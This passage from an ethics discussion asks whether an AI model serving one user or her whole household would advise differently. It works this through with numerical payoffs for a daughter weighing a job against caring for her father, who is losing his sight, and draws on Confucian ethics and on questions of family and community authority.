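An assistant that serves one user and an assistant that serves her household can give the same advice. With the payoffs from the earlier example, going beats staying by 12.5 to 9 in the daughter's full preference and by 15 to 14 in the family's total. Now suppose that her father is losing his sight and relies on her, so that her staying is worth 8 to him instead of 4. Going still beats staying in her full preference, by 12.5 to 11, but staying beats going in the family's total, by 18 to 15. An assistant that served her would help her go and perhaps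 look for someone to help her father, while one that served the household by adding up payoffs would recommend that she stay.

Fan would reject that sum because Confucian ethics doesn't try to maximize a total. The family would have to ask what a good daughter owes a father who is going blind, and what a good father owes a daughter with a career ahead of her. They might reach either answer.

If the daughter defers to her father, the result depends on how he decides. With the original payoffs, he would keep her at home, by 4 to 3, if he considered only himself, even though her full preference and the family's total both favour going. An assistant that respects her choice of method has to accept that outcome, but it could first ask whether she wants him to know how much the job means to her.

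A community would have authority only in unusual versions of the case. If an Indigenous nation had paid for her training in return for three years' work at its clinic, its officials could say whether she was free to leave. The neighbours have no such authority, but what they think of daughters who live alone might still affect her decision, because her mother has to go on living among them.
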